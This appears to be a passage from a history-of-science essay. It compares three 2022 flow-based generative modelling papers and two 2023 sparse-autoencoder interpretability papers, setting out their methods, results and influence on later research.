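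Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden emphasized that their method works with any smooth interpolant, meaning any smooth curve that starts at x₀ and ends at x₁, and that the curve itself can be optimized. They bounded the distance between the generated and true distributions in terms of the training error. For their trigonometric curve, they also derived a formula that converts the velocity into the score, the gradient of the log-density that diffusion models learn. They tested the method on two-dimensional patterns and tabular data, where it matched or beat flows trained by the older method with far less computation.

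Lipman's group wanted to train continuous flows at scale, which had previously taken too much computation. Its main test compared the new loss with the usual diffusion loss on the same network, using ImageNet, a large and varied image collection. At a resolution of 64 × 64, the diffusion loss gave an FID of 19.61 and needed 436 network evaluations per sample. Switching to the flow matching loss while keeping the diffusion path lowered these to 16.06 and 179, and switching to straight lines as well lowered them to 14.00 and 162. Most of the reduction in evaluations came from the loss, which fits the paper's focus on training rather than straightness.

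The papers overlap more than their framings suggest. The first version of Liu's paper, which appeared before Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden's, allowed any smooth curve between x₀ and x₁. Like Liu's group, Lipman's argued for straight lines. By Patinkin's central-message test, Liu's group would get no credit for the general family of curves, and readers have mostly credited it to Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden.

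### What grew from each version

Reflow has the clearest line of follow-on work. *On the Convergence and Straightness of Rectified Flow* (2024) studies how straight the paths become and keeps Liu's name for the method. Other groups have improved the training of rectified flows or straightened them piece by piece. But researchers also work on fast generation under the other names. *Flow map matching with stochastic interpolants*, which Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden wrote with Nicholas Boffi, presents a method that learns to jump between points on a path. Consistency flow matching defines straight flows by requiring the velocity to stay consistent along them.

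A paper's title may not show which version of a method it descends from. In 2024 Patrick Esser and colleagues published a large text-to-image model in a paper with "rectified flow transformers" in its title. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) and *Symmetrical Flow Matching* (2025) both cite that paper as their example of flow matching's success with images. It would therefore count as a descendant of Liu's rectified flow if classified by title, but of flow matching if classified by these later accounts.

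*Text-to-Image Rectified Flow as Plug-and-Play Priors* (2024) credits rectified flow to all three papers, then explains it in the notation of stochastic interpolants. It also states that flow matching and rectified flow run time in opposite directions, although both 2022 papers put noise at t = 0 and data at t = 1. This small error suggests that the differences between the original papers no longer mattered much to people using the method.

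The interpolant version led most directly to work on randomness. *Stochastic Interpolants* (2023) adds a separate noise term to the mixture of x₀ and x₁, so that one framework covers both deterministic flows and diffusions. But it came from the original group, and the 2022 paper had already made the link to diffusion. *Latent Stochastic Interpolants* (2026) is better evidence of steering because Singh and Lagun, at Poetiq AI and Google DeepMind, were outside that group. They start from the interpolant framework's ability to connect two arbitrary distributions and extend it to models that learn a compressed representation at the same time.

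Protein modelling appears under flow matching in both the 2024 guide and *Symmetrical Flow Matching*. Leon Klein, Andreas Krämer and Frank Noé also used that name in 2023, when they published a version for data with symmetries called equivariant flow matching. One might have expected scientific applications to favour stochastic interpolants too, since Albergo worked at a centre for cosmology and particle physics.

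Flow matching has the widest range of follow-on work. In the guide, Lipman and colleagues list systems for video, speech, audio and robotics, along with extensions to discrete data such as text and to curved spaces, where straight lines no longer exist. Lipman's earlier interest in curved spaces led both to the 2022 paper's closing proposal to extend flow matching to them and to the extension itself, which he and Chen carried out. He had co-written papers on flows in curved spaces in 2021 and July 2022, before flow matching appeared, so the extension is not strong evidence of steering. Several of the guide's authors also worked on the discrete version and on a further generalization, generator matching, but Andrew Campbell and colleagues developed a discrete version too.

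The name "flow matching" also came to cover an idea already present in rectified flow. In 2023, Alexander Tong and colleagues' *Improving and Generalizing Flow-Based Generative Models with Minibatch Optimal Transport* presented a generalized "conditional flow matching" that does not need to start from Gaussian noise. Liu's group had allowed any starting distribution from the beginning, and *Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge Matching* points out that, under suitable settings, conditional flow matching is identical to the first round of rectified flow. Researchers who wanted to start from a different distribution could therefore use a method that went by Lipman's term, "flow matching", without going back to Liu's work.

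### Separate programmes or separate citations

Attempts to unify the three began within months. *Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge Matching* placed them in one framework in March 2023, and *Stochastic Interpolants*, released the same month, included a section on rectification. It proves that, under a condition that keeps the straight lines from crossing, the straightened flow takes every starting point to the same endpoint as before, by a simpler route. Liu's group had described reflow as producing a new pairing of starting points and endpoints with a lower transport cost. The two accounts are compatible, because by Liu's own theorem the pairing stays the same exactly when the lines do not cross, but *Stochastic Interpolants* separates straightening a path from changing where it leads. Albergo, Boffi and Vanden-Eijnden (2025) is the journal version of that paper.

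The guide went further and cited all three 2022 papers as sources for "flow matching". Its simplest loss leaves out σ_min, the one detail that could have identified it as Lipman's version. Without σ_min, the loss matches Liu's original equation when the starting noise is Gaussian.

Recent papers mix the versions. *Variational Rectified Flow Matching* (2025) has two of the names in its title and cites the third. *Unlocking the Duality between Flow and Field Matching* (2026) describes one kind of stochastic interpolant as "also known as Flow Matching". *Velocity Scheduled Flow Matching* (July 2026) cites Lipman and Liu, and *What Does a Stream Model Buy You in Flow Matching?* (September 2026) cites all three versions. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (October 2026) credits flow matching to Lipman's group but sets the method up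 with a general interpolant I(X₀, X₁, t), much as Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden did, so tracing its ideas through that credit alone would miss the connection to their version.

For the shared loss, the three names mostly reflect citation habits within one research programme. "Flow matching" has become the usual general term, perhaps because it describes the training procedure without implying straight paths or randomness. Groups can also switch versions with almost no effort, so a reader who starts with one paper can still adopt the choices made in another.

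Reflow is the best candidate for a separate programme. It differs from anything in the other two papers, and later work on straightness explicitly builds on it. It is less clear whether reflow passes the counterfactual test. Researchers were already trying to make flows easier to simulate and to compress many-step models into one-step ones, so they would probably have achieved fast generation without Liu's paper. But they might have started retraining flows on their own pairs, and routinely measuring how straight the results are, later or not at all.

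## Two sparse autoencoder papers of autumn 2023: what each group did

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* on 15 September 2023. They worked at EleutherAI, an open research collective, and at other small AI safety groups. On 4 October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, published *Towards Monosemanticity*.

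Both groups wanted better units of analysis than neurons. One neuron in Anthropic's small test model, for example, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and both groups attributed such cases to superposition. As with the three flow papers, the two groups used almost the same loss. But they applied it to different parts of different models, used very different amounts of data, and judged the results by different tests.

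### A common ancestor

In September 2022 Anthropic researchers published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which showed that superposition can arise when small networks learn sparse features. They suggested three ways to get the features out: train a network with no superposition, apply dictionary learning to an ordinary trained network, or combine the two. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published an interim report on their attempt at the second, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

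They began with artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They drew twice as many random directions as the space had dimensions and made each data vector by adding up a few of them. Then they trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors and found the entry in the learned dictionary most similar to each true direction. The match was nearly perfect with a suitable sparsity penalty, even when the dictionary was several times larger than necessary. This surprised them a little, since an autoencoder could have reconstructed the data well from the wrong directions. The results looked different on the MLP activations of a small six-layer language model. The group could not tell whether it had found real features there, but published anyway so that others could start work.

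The link to the first 2023 paper is direct, because Sharkey supervised and co-authored it. Anthropic's link is looser, since its team was already considering dictionary learning before the interim report came out. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a set of informal research notes, the team wrote that it was now concentrating on that approach and that Sharkey's group had given it helpful comments. Some concerns about standard dictionary learning algorithms inclined it towards Sharkey's kind of autoencoder, although it had found such autoencoders fragile and sensitive to their settings. Trenton Bricken, the first author of Anthropic's paper, had commented on the interim report and replicated its experiments on artificial data. His work also influenced the report, which has an appendix following up his earlier finding about autoencoders trained on noisy inputs.

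Bricken and colleagues call the other project a "parallel investigation" motivated by *Toy Models of Superposition*. They also credit Sharkey's group with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several approaches. Robert Huben, who co-wrote the September paper, published *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) three days after Anthropic's paper appeared. He wrote that both teams had followed the interim report, though he did not know how directly it had inspired Anthropic, and he called the overlap a pleasant surprise and a form of replication. Sharkey later described the two papers as parallel works in complementary directions, and took them as partial support for Conjecture's policy of posting rough results early.

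The groups were also in touch. Cunningham's team had posted preliminary results online that summer, and Anthropic's paper discusses several of them. Anthropic thanked four of the September paper's five authors for comments, and Cunningham's team thanked Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to Anthropic's paper. Cunningham's team last revised their paper the day Anthropic's came out. By August 2024 Cunningham was co-writing Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

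The two papers are only partly a multiple discovery. The main experiments look independent, since Anthropic could not have planned, run and written up a study of that size in the nineteen days between the papers, but both groups knew the method from the same report. As with the two advances on prime gaps, later work may therefore resemble one of the papers because of their shared source.

### The two autoencoders

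Cunningham's group computed the latents c and the reconstruction x̂ of an activation vector x as follows:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

The matrix M has one row per latent, and each row is a dictionary vector of length one. Multiplying M by x measures how far x lies along each vector. The bias b shifts each measurement by a learned amount, usually downwards, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent stays off unless its measurement is large enough. Multiplying the latent activations by Mᵀ, which is M with its rows and columns exchanged, adds up the dictionary vectors, each multiplied by the activation of its latent.

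Anthropic's version has more parts:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here f holds the latents. The encoder W_e detects features, and the decoder W_d rebuilds the vector. They are separate matrices, and the columns of W_d are the dictionary vectors. The autoencoder also subtracts a learned vector b_d from the input and adds it back at the end. Bricken and colleagues found in tests on artificial data that this offset mattered a good deal.

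Both groups trained their autoencoders to minimize a loss of the same form:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the latents' activations, weighted by λ. (Cunningham's group wrote c for f and α for λ.) Every active latent adds to the penalty, so training turns a latent off wherever it reduces the reconstruction error by less than it adds to the penalty. Both groups fixed the length of the dictionary vectors because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, for example by doubling the vectors and halving the activations. Anthropic averaged the squared error over the entries of the vector, so a given λ does not have the same effect in the two papers.

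Both papers use a loss whose penalty is meant to turn unneeded latents off, but it also shrinks the ones that should be on. Sharkey and a reader discussed this flaw in comments on the interim report. For example, if one latent has to reproduce the number 2 and λ = 1, the loss is (2 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = 1.5 rather than 2.

### Tied and untied weights

Cunningham's autoencoder had tied weights, meaning it used the same vectors to detect features and to rebuild the input, while Anthropic's had untied weights. Cunningham's equations are a special case of Anthropic's, with W_e equal to the transpose of W_d and b_d set to zero.

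A small example shows what the extra freedom can do. The features A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8) are unit vectors in a plane, and they overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. The input is A alone.

With tied weights, an input of A alone gives latent A a value of 1 and latent B a value of 0.6, although B is absent. A bias of −0.6 brings latent B to zero. Latent A needs the same bias, because an input of B alone gives it a value of 0.6. But with that bias, an input of A alone activates latent A at only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the reconstruction is less than half as long as it should be. The autoencoder cannot correct this by lengthening the encoder's vectors, because they are also the dictionary vectors and have a fixed length.

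With untied weights, the encoder can use the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) without changing the dictionary vectors. These rows give 1 and 0 when applied to A, and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and 1 when applied to B. Each latent responds fully to its own feature and not to the other, without a bias. The first row in effect measures A and subtracts the evidence for B.

This separation is exact only because there are two features in two dimensions. A dictionary with more features than dimensions cannot remove all the overlap, but it can reduce the overlap between features that are easily confused. Bricken and colleagues saw this in their trained autoencoders. Three latents for text in base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, had similar dictionary vectors, but their encoder vectors were further apart. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work for a commentary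 published with the paper, found that the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and dictionary vectors was only 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction. In the example above it is 0.8.

Cunningham and colleagues gave three reasons for tying the weights. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the one that defines it. Tying also halves the memory needed and leaves only one direction to interpret. They found that it didn't reduce performance on the residual stream but sometimes did on MLP activations, and they used separate matrices for those layers. Huben's comparison lists tied weights as a difference between the teams but doesn't mention this exception. The choice of weights therefore depended partly on which activations each group studied.

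The September authors did not all agree about tying weights either. In the comments on Huben's post, Ewart doubted the argument for tying and pointed out that untied weights allow the kind of subtraction in the example. Huben liked tied weights because they make it simpler to remove a feature and see what changes. Huben would have preferred to settle the matter by checking which version gave more interpretable latents, but did not think the available measures of interpretability were reliable enough.

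### Different models and different amounts of data

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | a purpose-built model with 1 layer |
| Parameters, leaving out the vocabulary tables | 19 million and 300 million | about 200,000 |
| Activations studied | mainly the residual stream (512 or 1,024 numbers) | the MLP layer (512 neurons) |
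| Vectors used to train an autoencoder | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Latents per input dimension | 0.5 to 8 | 1 to 256 |
| Latents that never activate | left alone | reset during training |

The Pythia models are public, and EleutherAI trained them for research. By Huben's parameter counts, the larger one is about 1,500 times the size of Anthropic's model, but Anthropic used far more data. Huben put the September paper's training set at 10 million tokens, which would make Anthropic's 800 times as large. The range given in the September paper would make it 160 to 1,600 times as large. Cunningham and colleagues could finish a training run in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

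Each group had reasons for its choice of activations. Cunningham's group noted that there is little reason to expect the individual coordinates of a residual stream to mean anything, so another set of directions is needed. Anthropic's team had earlier analysed one-layer models with attention but no MLP layer, without decomposing activations. They could not do this once they added an MLP layer, and they described the resulting model as about the simplest language model they did not understand. A one-layer model can also be trained for a long time with little compute, and each latent has an almost linear effect on the model's output, so the effect is easy to read off.

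Anyone who had read the interim report could also have made either choice. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had used an untied autoencoder on MLP activations, and they suggested trying the residual stream as one way to explain their disappointing results. In a sense, Anthropic continued their experiment at a much larger scale, and Cunningham's group took up their suggestion.

Cunningham's group also tried MLP layers, with mixed success. Many latents were dead, meaning that they never activated on any text. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, leaving fewer working latents than neurons when the purpose was to have more. The group planned to restart dead latents in future work, which Anthropic's team already did. At four points in training, the team found latents that had not activated for 12,500 steps and reset them to respond to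 inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. In the dictionary of 4,096 latents that the team studied most closely, only 168 were dead at the end, although the team also left another 292 out of its analysis because they were so rarely active.

### Whether the latents are interpretable

Cunningham's main test was an automated score that OpenAI researchers had introduced earlier in 2023:

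1. Run the language model on many short passages of text and record how strongly a latent responds to each token.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the passages with the strongest responses, and ask it what the latent detects.
3. Give that explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the latent's activations on ten other passages, five with strong responses and five chosen at random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

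The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent that scored 0.55 responds to the letter W and words that begin with it. The latent that scored −0.11 was explained as responding to actions by a subject or object, but that explanation had no predictive value.

The group compared 150 latents per layer with directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions whose values are as independent as possible. They also tested random directions and the individual coordinates of the residual stream. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the sparse autoencoder scored far higher than any of these. By the second-to-last layer, ICA scored about as well, and in the last layer the autoencoder had hardly any advantage. Cunningham and colleagues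 thought the scoring method might partly explain this, since late features may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown.

Dictionaries with fewer latents than the space has dimensions scored about as well on interpretability as larger ones. This complicates the superposition explanation, because such a dictionary cannot contain more features than dimensions. The group answered that larger dictionaries explain more of the activations at the same level of interpretability. Still, the result suggests that a high score alone is not evidence that a method has undone superposition.

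Anthropic trusted human judgment more than any metric. Jermyn rated a sample of latents and neurons out of 14, without knowing which were which. The score covered how confident Jermyn was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text that caused the activation and the tokens that the activation made more likely. Jermyn rated weak activations as well as strong ones, because a neuron that responds to several things can seem to have one meaning if one sees only its strongest examples. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not even form a hypothesis. The difference is very large, but it rests on 162 latents and neurons and a single rater, who co-wrote the paper.

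The team also used an automated score, for which Claude wrote the explanations and made the predictions. The team again sampled activations of all strengths. Cunningham's test mixed the most strongly activating passages with random ones, so a predictor can do well on it just by telling strong activations from zero. The two papers' scores therefore measure somewhat different things.

For its most useful control, Anthropic randomly shuffled the weights of its language model, which destroyed whatever the model had learned, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting activations. The latents from the scrambled model got a higher median automated score than those from the real one. Many of the scrambled model's latents respond to a single token wherever it occurs, which is easy to explain and predict. The real model's latents did better in human ratings and in a second automated test, in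 which Claude had to guess which tokens a latent would make more likely.

This result somewhat weakens Cunningham's main evidence. A high automated score may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the language model has learned, and the September paper has no scrambled model for comparison. Its comparison with PCA and ICA is still informative because all the methods ran on the same activations. It shows that sparse autoencoders find more explainable directions than the other methods, but not whether the model uses those directions.

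### Whether the latents affect the model's behaviour

Neither autoencoder receives information about how the language model later uses its activations. So if changing a latent alters the output in a way that fits the latent's supposed meaning, that is separate evidence that the latent plays a role in the model's computation.

Cunningham's group tested this with indirect object identification, a task in which the model reads that Alice and Bob went to a shop and that Alice gave a snack to someone, and has to supply "Bob". The researchers ran Pythia-410M on a second version of the sentence with Vanessa in Bob's place and saved the latents. Then they ran the original sentence and patched selected latents, replacing their activations with the saved ones. At each token position i, the residual stream vector became

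x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Σ (c̄ᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ) fⱼ, summed over the latents j in the selected set.

Here cᵢⱼ is the activation of latent j on the original sentence, c̄ᵢⱼ is its activation on the Vanessa sentence, and fⱼ is its dictionary vector. The group used an existing search algorithm to choose which latents to patch first, and measured success by how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence. In the twelfth of the model's 24 layers, sparse autoencoders reached a given closeness with fewer patches and smaller changes than PCA. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty had no such advantage, so the advantage seems to come from sparsity. But the sparser dictionaries reconstruct activations less accurately, so they could not bring the predictions as close, however many latents the researchers patched.

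The patching test is probably the strongest evidence in the September paper, because it compares methods by their effects on the model and does not depend on anyone's explanations, but it covers only one simple task. The group also included a few case studies. One latent responds to apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the probability the model assigns to "s" as the next token. Another predicts a closing parenthesis, and the group traced the latents in earlier layers that activate it, which cannot be done in a one-layer model.

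Anthropic's case studies are much more detailed. The longest concerns a latent for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Switching the latent off makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at a high value makes the model produce Arabic after a list of numbers. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of foreign languages. The team did the same analysis for Hebrew, base64 and DNA sequences. It acknowledges choosing these examples because simple rules can identify such text, so they show that good latents exist, but the evidence about the typical latent comes from the ratings.

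### The number of features

When Anthropic's team trained larger dictionaries on the same layer, they found groups of narrower latents in place of single broad ones. They called this feature splitting. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, and the dictionary with 4,096 had three. One of the three responded mostly to letters and another to digits. The third, which initially puzzled the researchers, responded to base64 strings that decode to readable text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more for base64.

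Splitting raises the question of whether any dictionary size is correct. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there may be an ideal set of features that smaller dictionaries summarize, but they allowed that the question may have no well-defined answer. When Cunningham's group varied the penalty, accuracy fell smoothly as sparsity rose, with no bend in the curve to mark a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition.

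To check that its latents were more than a product of one training run, Anthropic trained a second language model from a different random start, then trained a dictionary on that model. For each latent in the first dictionary, the team looked for the latent in the second whose activations matched best. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when the team matched neurons the same way. The team calls this kind of agreement universality and notes that two models with the same design and training text are the easiest possible case for it.

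### No satisfactory measure of success

In most of machine learning, researchers can judge whether a method works by its error on new data. Anthropic's team looked for an equivalent measure but had "yet to find anything satisfactory". In May it had proposed using the total information needed to write down the dictionary and the activations of its latents. This measure gave the correct number of features on artificial data, but on real activations it did not generally match people's judgments of which latents were interpretable. The team relied instead on inspecting latents by hand, checking how often they were active, measuring reconstruction error, and testing on artificial data.

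The two papers report the effects of reconstruction error in ways that are hard to compare. In Anthropic's paper, replacing the MLP layer's activations with the main autoencoder's output harms the language model's predictions 21% as much as removing the layer does. For the largest dictionary, the figure was 5.5%. Cunningham and colleagues report perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Replacing the residual stream at one layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised perplexity from 25 to 40, which is a serious loss. But everything the later layers use passes through the residual stream, while in Anthropic's model attention can still affect the output without going through the MLP layer.

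A dictionary does well on Cunningham's tests if it scores higher than other methods and allows precise edits, and on Anthropic's if its latents still make sense on close reading and reappear in another model.

### In what sense they are the same result

Huben's list of similarities and differences is mostly accurate. It is weakest on the tests, as Huben warned it might be. Huben leaves out feature splitting and universality, and lists both groups as having inspected latents by hand, although only Anthropic used a blind rater and a scoring scale.

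The two papers do not meet the standard of proved equivalence. Their losses have the same form, but the tied autoencoder is only a special case of the untied one, and a theorem about the equations would not show that two autoencoders trained on different activations find the same features. The evidence that they do is encouraging but limited to a few examples. Anthropic's team noticed that some of its latents, including one for German text, resembled latents that Logan Smith, of Cunningham's team, had found in a residual stream.

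The two papers come close to meeting the standard of joint credit. Each group acknowledged the other's work within days, Sharkey credits both, and one reader of Huben's post called this a period of multiple discovery. Anyone counting citations will have to watch for a change of name, because the conference version of the September paper lists its authors in a different order, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

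Either paper would be enough to persuade a reader that sparse autoencoders can find units in a language model that are more interpretable than neurons or coordinates. This duplication is useful, since Bricken and colleagues cite the September results as a reason to think that their own would hold in models with more than one layer. But a reader who wanted to decompose an MLP layer into many more features than neurons would need Anthropic's method. Only the September paper gives evidence that the approach works in an ordinary model with many layers, or that it beats PCA at a specific edit.

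The groups also had different plans for their next work. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to try other designs, including autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output rather than its activations, and to trace how features in one layer cause features in the next. In a short summary of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's team wrote that the main obstacle to interpreting large models was now engineering rather than science, and that its next challenge was to scale the method to frontier models.

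## What later interpretability research took from each of the two papers

Later papers mostly cite the two 2023 papers together, as sources of one method. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, cites both and then gives a single set of equations. These have untied weights, as in Anthropic's version, but leave out the offset that Anthropic subtracted from the input, so they match neither paper exactly. A joint citation cannot show which paper a researcher worked from. Better evidence comes from which choices later researchers made where the two papers differed, and from what they wrote about the source of those choices.

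### How Anthropic's recipe reached other groups

Bricken and colleagues trained their one-layer model on public text to make the work easier to reproduce, and added an appendix of advice on training sparse autoencoders. Outsiders still needed a model and working code. Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, repeated the main experiment on a public one-layer model with 2,048 MLP neurons. He trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on 2 billion tokens, which took about 12 hours on one GPU. Six of the first eight latents he looked at seemed interpretable, excluding those that were almost never active. He released two trained autoencoders, a tutorial and some very rough training code. By May 2024, at least eight other forum posts had linked to his post about the replication.

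One of those posts was Marks and Mueller (2023), *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*. Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller needed dictionaries for a project, so they trained some on Pythia-70M, a model that Cunningham's group had also studied. They mentioned that group's code in a footnote but built their own library on Anthropic's design, including its untied weights, dictionary vectors of length one, and scheme for resetting dead latents. They also took from Nanda a storage-saving buffer that holds activations from a few thousand passages and refills when it is half empty.

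*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, February 2024) combined the two versions more fully. Joseph Bloom trained an autoencoder on the residual stream at each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, an older public model. He used untied weights, Nanda's buffer, an offset set up as Anthropic recommended, and ghost gradients, a trick from Anthropic's monthly research notes that pushes dead latents towards whatever the autoencoder is failing to reconstruct. Bloom soon found that he had implemented ghost gradients wrongly, although the autoencoders were still good. Anthropic's team also had a bug in its version, and saw little benefit from the trick in its first tests on larger models. Bloom had adopted the trick before Anthropic knew whether it was worth using, which is strong evidence of Anthropic's influence.

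Nanda's replication also raised a puzzle for Anthropic's team. About 60% of his latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these had almost the same encoder vector, although their dictionary vectors pointed in many directions. A second autoencoder with a different random start found the same encoder direction. Nanda could not work out what this direction meant. A reader of his post suggested that the latents were dying and had converged on a direction that kept them switched off.

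Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for February 2024 gave a similar explanation with a specific mechanism. Some neurons are only weakly active on any text. Because the autoencoder subtracts an offset from every input, those neurons give the encoder a nearly constant signal, through which training can switch off a failing latent. Cunningham's autoencoders had no such offset, so this small piece of follow-on research probably depended on Anthropic's version.

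### What came from the September paper

Details borrowed from the September paper are harder to find, but one clear case is *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, by Luke Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024). They trained several autoencoders in parallel and rewarded them for learning similar features. They tied the weights, citing Cunningham and colleagues for the claim that this halves the number of parameters with little effect on performance. Cunningham and colleagues had also reported that tying sometimes reduced performance on MLP data, but the later paper leaves out this exception, even though its language-model experiments used MLP outputs.

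Most work on larger models has used the residual stream, so it looks like a more important inheritance, but the people who chose it gave reasons other than precedent. Bloom wanted to analyse the summed output of all earlier layers, and compared this with the logit lens, an older technique that reads off a model's provisional prediction at each layer. Anthropic's team also switched to the residual stream when it moved to a large model in 2024, partly because the stream is narrower than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute.

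*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) looks from its topic like a follow-up to the September paper, but it builds more on Anthropic's work. Lawson's group trained a single autoencoder on the residual streams of all the layers of small Pythia models. One of their example sentences, about John and Mary going to a store, comes from the indirect object identification task that Cunningham's group had used for patching. However, they credit the standard design to Anthropic's paper, and their reason for studying the residual stream goes back to a 2021 Anthropic paper on how transformers work. The problem they set out to solve, that a concept may be spread over several layers, also came from Anthropic's team.

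*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the work that Cunningham's group had planned. It was the project for which Samuel Marks and Mueller had needed dictionaries. The researchers wanted to find which latents in Pythia-70M produce a given behaviour and how latents in one layer affect those in the next. In one task, the model reads "The teacher" or "The teachers" and has to prefer "is" or "are". They measured this preference as the difference between the log-probabilities of the two verbs, then asked how much the difference would change if a latent's activation took the value it has on the other phrase.

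Patching every latent separately would mean running the model thousands of times, so they used an estimate. In its simplest form it is

effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a_other − a_original)

If m rises by 0.5 for each unit of a latent's activation, and that activation would fall from 2 to 0, the estimated effect is −1. A couple of passes through the model give this estimate for all the latents at once. The group mostly used a more accurate version that averages the slope over ten points between the two values. They also added an extra component for the part of each activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that the explanation would not leave it out.

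Fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's performance on the agreement tasks, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The group also applied the method to a classifier meant to tell professors from nurses. In its training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it had largely learned to detect gender. The researchers read through the 67 latents that mattered most, judged 55 irrelevant to the task, and removed them. On data with equal numbers of men and women in each job, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. They could not do the same with neurons, because hardly any were interpretable enough to judge.

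Marks and colleagues write that they "closely follow" Anthropic's paper in training the autoencoders, though their public model, patching and known task seem to place the work in the September paper's line. They trace their way of measuring effects to earlier work on causal mediation, including a 2020 paper by Jesse Vig and others that Cunningham's group had cited for the same purpose. Their most direct link to the September paper is Logan Riggs, who co-wrote it and whom they thank for help with training.

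### Anthropic's own programme

Bricken and colleagues already had preliminary results on larger models when they named scaling as their next goal. They calculated that an autoencoder with 100 latents per neuron, on an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. Training it might cost more than training the language model. They saw this as an advantage because frontier laboratories are good at large engineering problems.

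Members of the team then applied the method to an eight-layer model and connected that work to the goal of scaling in a note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. In May 2024 the company published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary shared by several layers, followed that October. In March 2025 the team published its circuit-tracing work, which maps how features combine to produce a particular answer.

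By then the two groups had partly merged. *SplInterp* (2025) cites Cunningham as an author of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) cites him as an author of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one of the circuit-tracing papers. He also co-wrote the note on training methods in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2025. Samuel Marks had joined the company too. Anthropic's work after 2023 therefore cannot be treated as following from Anthropic's version alone.

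Circuit tracing also drew on outside work. Its main tool is a kind of transcoder, which reconstructs an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single vector. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Nanda published a paper on transcoders in June 2024. Six months earlier, Marks and Mueller had tried much the same thing at a colleague's suggestion, calling it an "MLP stretcher". The results seemed decent, but Marks and Mueller did not pursue the idea. Several people were evidently close to this step, regardless of which 2023 paper they had read.

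Feature splitting is a better candidate for an idea that spread specifically from Anthropic's paper. Later researchers use Anthropic's term and credit Bricken's group with the finding, and it became the starting point for work on what goes wrong in large dictionaries. Cunningham and colleagues had noticed something similar when they found a latent for apostrophes before "s" and separate ones for apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". They put these in an appendix, as an example of how specific latents can be, and did not study how the number of such latents changes with dictionary size. Their observation had little effect, as with Camille Jordan's theorem on permutation groups, which he also did not stress.

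### The strongest links under the three tests

The training recipe is the best example of one version steering later research. The published versions clearly differed on tying weights and resetting dead latents, and the spread of Anthropic's version is well documented. It passed from Anthropic's paper into Marks and Mueller's library, which Karvonen and colleagues used to train more than 200 autoencoders. It also reached many smaller projects through Nanda and Bloom. Most of these researchers were outsiders with no earlier commitment to Anthropic's version, and some knew that the other group's code was available.

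Without Anthropic's paper, the training recipe would probably have reached much the same form, perhaps some months later and without Anthropic's scheme for resetting dead latents. Marks and Mueller would probably still have used untied weights, because they trained on MLP outputs, and both Sharkey's interim report and Cunningham's group had untied the weights for MLP data. Cunningham's group also planned to restart dead latents.

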